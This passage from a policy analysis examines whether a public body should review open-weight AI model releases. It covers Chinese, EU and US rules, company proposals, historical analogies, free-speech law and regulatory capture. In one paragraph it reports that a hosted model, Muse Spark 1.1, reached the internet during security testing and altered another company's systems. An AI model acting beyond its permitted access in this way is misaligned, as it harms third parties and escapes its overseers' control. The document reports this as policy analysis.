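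The ministries also propose bans on 14 of the 40 technologies. One ban would cover AI-driven generation of malicious code. Another would cover models trained on China's "core data", the official category for data most important to national security, and then offered as a service. AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities would need only a licence. It is unclear how officials would classify a general-purpose model that can do harmless work and also write malicious code. The ministry has not said which companies' models the list would cover.

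China takes almost the opposite approach to hosted models from Lutnick, who treated foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5 as an export. The Chinese ministry says the proposed controls on models would not cover foreign access through an API, an app or a website. They would cover installing a restricted model on servers abroad, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports. The controls would therefore apply when a Chinese company hands over the weights.

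The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Token Runner found no final version on the ministry's pages on 28 October. But from the day of the announcement until the final list is in force, companies must register before they export any technology on the draft list. They must state who will receive the technology, in which country, what it is for and how much they expect to earn. The form suits a sale to a known customer better than a release of files that anyone can download.

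Chinese companies have begun to register open releases. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account affiliated with state television said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. MiniMax confirmed to the Hong Kong stock exchange the next day that it had registered. Registration is not a licence, and the announcement does not require officials to test a model before a company registers it.

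Large releases have continued. In November Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. People's Daily, a Communist Party newspaper, described it as the world's largest open model by number of weights and presented the release as part of China's leadership in open-source AI (*国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次*, 2026).

### Duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements if they publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish the training data summary.

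The exemption depends on the licence as well as the files. The European Commission said in guidelines from July 2025 that a licence does not count as free and open-source if it requires some users to get a separate commercial licence. Kimi K3's licence requires this of large hosts, so Moonshot probably cannot use the exemption.

These duties apply to every open-weight developer whose model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks from the most capable models that could affect the whole Union. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and in the Chinese draft. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models trained with fewer operations as posing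 systemic risk.

OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took about 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Even if the chips had run at full speed throughout, which no real training run achieves, the total would be 2.1 million × 3,600 × 10^15, or about 7.6 × 10^24 operations. So gpt-oss-120b was probably below the European threshold, and OpenAI tested it more thoroughly than the Act would have required.

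The provider of a model above the threshold must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. These last two duties fit open weights poorly, because a provider cannot monitor other people's copies or guard files that anyone can download.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the Act's voluntary code of practice agree to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why. They publish summaries only if this is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but it can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. Companies do not need the Commission to approve the report before they release a model, but the Commission can later order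 them to restrict or recall it.

### Who can refuse

The table compares the two company decisions with the rules that governments now apply or propose.

| Decision or rules | Who decides on release | Evidence | Can anyone else refuse beforehand? | Are the reasons public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | OpenAI | Tests of a deliberately worsened version, with outside review of the method | The reviewers could not | Yes, in detail |
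| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Two governments tested its hacking abilities; Moonshot's own safety tests are unclear | The Chinese government could have | Apparently not in any detail |
| US federal framework | The developer | Voluntary tests; American open-weight models are reportedly exempt | Not under the framework | The White House had no plans to publish the framework |
| California, SB 53 | The developer | Its own risk assessment | No | Large developers must publish a summary |
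| EU AI Act | The developer | Evaluations and a risk assessment, for models with systemic risk | No, but the Commission can act afterwards | Partly; full reports go to the AI Office |
| China, draft controls | The developer, with a licence for models on the restricted list | Size, training compute and ranking determine whether a model needs a licence | Yes for banned technologies; licences for other open releases would be automatic | The criteria are public; reasons for individual decisions may not be |

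## Whether a public body should review releases

American and European developers can publish a model's weights without anyone's permission. Under public review, a body that answers to the public would examine a planned release first. Supporters of review disagree about whether this body should be able to refuse a release, and opponents doubt that governments would use such a power well.

### The case for review

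A developer that publishes a dangerous model bears only a small part of the harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a release earns a company $100 million and has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs the world $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, a hundred times the gain. But a company worth $5 billion can lose at most $5 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million and publishing looks profitable.

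Making companies pay for the damage they cause helps only until they go bankrupt. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) adds that holding a company liable after a catastrophe does not undo it. A government can let a company release a hosted model and order its withdrawal if something goes wrong, but published weights can't be withdrawn, so the government has to act before they are released.

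A reviewer would also see evidence from several developers, while each developer sees mainly its own. This would weaken the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic developer decides for everyone. Governments also have experts on biological and nuclear weapons, as well as classified intelligence about likely attackers. Khan warns that the agencies with this knowledge do not yet have the clearances and procedures to use it when testing AI models.

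*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) uses Meta's Muse Spark models as an example. During security testing, the hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. In August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that it makes no sense to test the newer version less rigorously just because Meta plans to publish it. If anything, it needs more testing, because Meta could not withdraw it after publication.

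Developers also receive only a small part of the benefits of publishing, since a hospital that downloads a model pays nothing for it. A company may therefore keep a model closed even when publishing it would do a lot of good. Most proposals for review would not change this, because they would let a reviewer stop a release but not require one.

### What the main proposals would require

In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei called for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei thinks the tests should settle whether open weights add risk, so nobody has to decide this in advance.

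In a framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) also asks developers to hire external evaluators and disclose the results. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the framework would let governments block a model that poses a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" and impose fines tied to worldwide revenue. In an essay quoted by Coin Insider, Amodei wrote that the release of models that fail should be "blocked or reversed". Reversal is possible only for hosted models, so a government would have to block an open-weight model before its release.

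OpenAI published a weaker plan in the same month. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend changes. It could not block a release, and the developer would only have to publish the findings and its response. Khan concludes that this is closer to advice than to a mandatory check. The plan suits hosted models better than open-weight ones, because a developer that ignores a warning can still withdraw a hosted model later. If the developer of an open-weight model ignores a warning, it cannot withdraw the model, and the published findings may show attackers what the model can do.

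Just Security proposes that developers pass tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control before their models can enter the American market. The government could remove a model from the market if later tests found a fault. Moonshot could still publish Kimi K3's weights from Beijing without approval, but American cloud companies could not offer the model until it had passed. This would protect ordinary customers from a faulty model but do much less against criminals, who could download the weights anyway.

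The Centre for Future Generations, a research group in Brussels, wants openness to depend on how safe a developer can show its model to be. Its report *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that most models stay open. If a model is above a safety threshold but would still be useful to science, its developer could let approved researchers download the weights or use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them access to the weights. Some models might become too dangerous for any open release.

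Özcan and colleagues compare the approved downloads to the UK Biobank, which gives only vetted researchers access to its medical data. A downloaded copy can still leak, as Meta's first LLaMA model did. The scheme also depends on standards that nobody has written yet. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to start writing them, because formal international standards take too long.

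The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026) addresses the problem of companies publishing too little. The leading American laboratories want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. Under the brief's proposal, only laboratories that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models pass independent risk evaluations, would receive the exemption. It would not cover harm that the models cause. Such a schedule would make releases easier to plan around, but it would also put pressure on evaluators to approve models on time.

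### How a review could work

A law has to state which models need review. Anthropic's proposal would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to Quartz (2026). Training compute is easy to measure before a release, but it only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is. That threshold would probably have missed gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI thought worth testing thoroughly. Distillation also lets a developer build a capable model with less compute. A better rule would combine the compute threshold with a short test of dangerous abilities for smaller models. NTIA had already advised the US government to set criteria for which models need testing before anyone publishes their weights.

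The reviewer could not examine every derivative, since people publish around 200 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone every day. It would have to examine the original model, assuming that somebody will alter it, and review a derivative separately only if its maker had added a great deal of training.

That assumption also answers the common objection that testing an open-weight model is pointless because people can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can sometimes remove a closed model's safeguards too. A better reply is that the reviewer should test the model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The reviewer also needs to know what similar models already make possible and what good the release would do.

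Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers submit a safety case, a structured argument that links each claim about safety to evidence. A reviewer could then see which claims the evidence fails to support. But Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure the risk of loss of control or of AI systems speeding up their own development, and that even tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons lack agreed methods. A reviewer would have more evidence to work with if it started with cyberattacks and biological weapons, for which governments and companies already run tests.

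The reviewer also needs more options than yes and no. According to SmarterX, the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab has proposed starting with access through a monitored API and widening it, up to full publication, as evidence of safety accumulates. The table shows four possible decisions and whether the reviewer could later change them.

| Decision | When it might make sense | Can the reviewer change it later? |
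|---|---|---|
| Publish | Even without safeguards, the model adds little danger | No |
| Host first | The danger is uncertain and monitored use could reveal more | Yes |
| Delay until a set date | Defenders need time to repair known flaws | Yes, until that date |
| Refuse | The model would give serious new help to people planning mass killing | Yes, the developer can apply again |

Reviews also need deadlines, since a model can become outdated within a year. The current American framework gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with trusted partners, according to Enterprise DNA (2026). OpenAI's plan also sets a deadline but lets the developer release its model if CAISI misses it. Khan points out that the review would then be weakest when the agency is busiest. If CAISI could finish two reviews a month and developers submitted three, one model in three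 would be released without a completed review. If developers had to wait instead, the backlog after a year would be 12 models, or six months of work for CAISI.

Khan suggests extending a missed deadline for a limited time, which is sensible for open-weight models. For hosted models, automatic permission does less damage, because the government can finish the review after the release and still order a withdrawal. The law could therefore set different rules for open-weight and hosted models. Either way, the government has to pay for enough staff. A draft bill in Congress implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, which has to compete with AI companies for the same experts.

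A developer should be able to appeal a refusal in court. An appeal against an approval is harder to arrange, because it is useless once people have downloaded the weights. The reviewer could announce an approval a week or two before it takes effect, so that other agencies, outside scientists and foreign governments have time to object.

The reviewer should also publish its reasons, although it may have to leave out details that would help someone build a weapon. Khan criticises OpenAI's plan because it would let companies decide what to remove from their own reports. She proposes that companies file a complete version confidentially with the regulator, and that someone independent settle disputes about what the public can see. In the United States, Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions*, the administration has not released even the framework, so it is unclear which models the framework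 covers.

### Earlier reviews of steps that are hard to undo

Cryptographers tried voluntary review in the 1980s. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared that academic research would help other countries protect their secrets. In 1981 a study group of the American Council on Education recommended that researchers send papers on cryptography to the agency before publishing them. The NSA could ask for changes, but researchers could refuse.

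In 1989 Xerox sent the NSA a paper on new methods of encryption by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. But a copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet, and the NSA could not get it back. Encryption later became the basis of secure online banking and shopping, so the agency would have done a lot of harm if it had suppressed such research more widely.

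The government also failed when it tried a court order. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, according to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025).

Withholding has sometimes worked. Mark and Scher also describe how physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, kept some of their results secret before and during the Second World War. One unpublished result showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. The few physicists who knew the result all wanted to keep it from Germany, whereas Merkle's paper reached someone who wanted the public to have it.

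Biologists faced a similar decision in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. In December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which had no power to block publication, advised the teams and the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

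Three months later the board reversed its advice. Kawaoka and Fouchier had revised their papers, and officials had not found a workable way to give the details only to scientists who needed them. The board backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, and both papers appeared in full by June 2012. The Dutch government did have legal power over Fouchier's paper, because the paper needed an export licence. Fouchier applied under protest and got one.

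Part of the board's problem was that it had no good option between publishing the details and withholding them. An AI developer does have such an option, because it can host its model and let people use it without giving them the weights. The H5N1 case also shows why a reviewer should prepare these options in advance. The board learned of the research only after the teams had finished it and submitted their papers, when several people already had the details.

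The European Union has a much stricter system for genetically modified organisms. Directive 2001/18/EC states that these organisms can reproduce and cross borders, and that the effects of releasing them may be irreversible. Companies need consent before a field trial and again before selling a product. They must submit a risk assessment and can increase the scale of release only if the earlier steps appear safe. Consent to sell lasts at most ten years before it needs renewal.

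The directive gives national authorities 90 days for their first assessment, but if other countries object, the decision moves to the EU level, where it can take many years. Pioneer, an American seed company, applied in 2001 to sell a modified maize for planting. In 2013 an EU court ruled that the European Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application, but the Commission still did not approve the maize. A World Trade Organization panel had found in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay in approving modified products.

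The delays in approving genetically modified crops are the best historical evidence for the fear that review turns into a ban. Scientific academies have found no evidence that the modified crops on sale are less safe to eat than ordinary ones, so the delays probably harmed farmers more than they improved food safety. A review system for AI could avoid some of this problem by giving one body the final decision and setting a deadline for every stage. That would be harder in an international system, where each government may want a veto.

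### Free speech and the burden of proof

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially hostile to rules that block publication in advance. Whether this protection covers model weights depends partly on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals court held that its source code, the version people write and read, was speech, because cryptographers use code to express ideas. The court did not extend this to the machine-readable version. It later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled before the court could rule again.

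In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that weights resemble the machine-readable version. Even an expert cannot understand an idea by reading billions of numbers, and people publish weights mainly so that computers can run them. He cites the law professor Orin Kerr's point that almost anything can convey information about itself, so a padlock is not speech just because giving someone one is a good way to explain how it works.

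Paradis (2024) disagrees in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. A language model's weights encode a large collection of human writing, and developers make many choices about what to include. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained on those of its rival MSNBC. Weights are unreadable without software, but so is a digital photograph, which the law protects. Paradis concludes that restrictions on language models must meet the strictest constitutional test, which requires the government to show a compelling reason and keep the restriction narrow. He adds that national security laws have sometimes passed this test.

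Rozenshtein is more convincing about what most people do with weights, but Paradis is right that being unreadable does not by itself settle whether weights are speech. No court has decided the question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, avoids it by arguing that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

Mark and Scher list four such protections. The law must set clear standards for approval, officials must decide promptly, developers must be able to go to court, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. They think a review with these features would probably be constitutional even if weights counted as speech. They also think Congress would have to pass a new law, since courts are unlikely to let an agency claim such a large power on its own. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where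 Scher works, describes the analysis as a starting point on its page for the paper (Mark 2025, in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*).

The fourth protection could change which models developers can release. Existing tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, so developers could hardly ever release a very capable model if they had to prove safety. Requiring the government to prove danger would allow the release of models with uncertain risks. Under one compromise, the developer would have to supply the model and run the required tests, and the government would have to show from the results that the release posed a specific, serious danger.

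The government could probably do this more easily for biological weapons than for loss of control. Mark and Scher point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping terrorist groups, even through training in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States. A model that helps people make weapons is closer to that case than one that might someday escape human control.

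In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield give examples of reviews that would fail even a lenient constitutional test. Officials might reject every application unread, or set standards they know nobody can meet. Free-speech law therefore limits how an American reviewer could work, but it probably doesn't rule out review.

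### Political abuse and capture

A government that can refuse a model because it helps people make weapons might also refuse one because its answers criticise the president. China already examines AI services for political content before developers can offer them to the public. According to Paradis, audits of training data and answers lead Chinese developers to remove material the government dislikes. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that protecting AI output as speech is clearly better than letting a government decide which answers AI systems may give.

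A law can reduce the risk of censorship by letting the reviewer block a release only for a short list of dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and by barring the reviewer from considering the political views in a model's output. Courts have to be able to enforce those limits. In a country where courts cannot overrule the government, the risk of censorship may be a good enough reason to oppose review altogether.

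Officials in the United States have made arbitrary decisions even without a formal review process. The Commerce Secretary stopped foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 with only a letter, and Congress had to ask for the evidence afterwards. MacCarthy thinks the current framework is voluntary in name only, because companies that refuse to cooperate face the threat of export controls. A law with fixed standards and a right of appeal would give officials less freedom than they have now, if it also stopped them from using their older powers to bypass it.

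Companies could also use the review to their own advantage. In the headline of *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good". As he notes, Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, so it could gain if its competitors had to keep theirs closed. Just Security also says Anthropic's policies on distillation would indirectly eliminate open-source competitors, but it supports Anthropic's call for testing.

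Companies can capture an agency in less visible ways than asking for a favourable rule. Khan observes that whoever designs the tests decides in practice what counts as dangerous, and OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods together with the industry. CAISI would also have to hire people from the companies it examines, because few others know how to do the work, and some of those hires will want to return. Khan recommends that the agency keep the final say over its methods, publish them and have outsiders check them, and that staff stay out of decisions about their former employers.

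Paying for tests is especially hard for open-weight developers, who earn little from people who download their models. Khan warns that a start-up would face these costs just as it became able to compete with the largest companies. The government could pay for the tests and run them itself, which is practical while there are only about five leading American developers. Auditors would then not depend on the companies they audit for income. These measures make regulatory capture less likely, though a small agency facing some of the world's richest companies will never be completely free of it.

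Farahany describes a different approach, proposed by the scholar Ho, in which the government would collect reports of actual harm, as it does for medicines. This would require less guesswork about future dangers and leave companies less room to shape the rules. But while a regulator can withdraw a harmful medicine once reports arrive, it would often learn of harm from open weights too late. The developer also could not supply many reports, because it cannot see how people use their copies of the model. Reports of harm would still help the reviewer judge the next model.

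### Foreign developers and unobserved use

Most of the best open-weight models come from China, where an American reviewer has no authority. If the reviewer refused to let an American company publish a model while an equally capable Chinese one was available, criminals would use the Chinese model and the American company would lose customers without any gain in safety.

A national review can still lower the risk when nobody has yet published a comparable model. If ten developers each independently have a 10% chance of mistakenly publishing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does so is 65%, an effect known as the unilateralist's curse. If a national reviewer covers five of the developers, the chance falls to 41% if it catches all of their mistakes and 54% if it catches half. That reduction is worthwhile for a very serious danger, but modest compared with what a worldwide review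 could achieve.

MacCarthy thinks governments can also restrict foreign models after publication. He compares a ban to gun laws, which improve public safety even though some criminals keep guns, and notes that the United States can enforce its laws against Hugging Face and the large cloud companies. The comparison works for casual users but less well for determined ones, because weights, unlike guns, can be copied for free, and people can get them from Chinese platforms or from each other.

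Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. MacCarthy says the United States and China already work together against child abuse networks and online scams, and that requiring safety tests for models sold in America would give China a reason to cooperate. China's draft export controls show that it is at least willing to create a licensing system for model weights, though it plans to approve open releases automatically.

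Until there is such an agreement, a national reviewer should compare each model with what people can already download anywhere in the world, and quickly approve any release that would add almost no danger. The objection about foreign developers therefore defeats the case for blocking models that have public equivalents, but not the case for blocking one that is well ahead of them. The comparison also gives reviewers a reason to concentrate on a few models, which would help with staffing and delays.

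Review could also drive users to services that nobody monitors, an effect Gomes warns of. MacCarthy welcomes some of this effect, because ordinary companies avoid products available only underground. But the users who do go there are harder to monitor, and they include both criminals and security researchers with good reasons to use a powerful model.

The warning applies mainly to bans on weights that are already public, because people need a copy to use a model in secret. If a reviewer refuses publication beforehand, the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor its use, unless someone steals the weights. People who need such a model may still turn to a less safe foreign one if the developer offers them no access. A refusal should therefore normally come with hosted access, including for defenders whose legitimate questions look like attacks. People who need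 the weights themselves would still have only the weaker models they can download.
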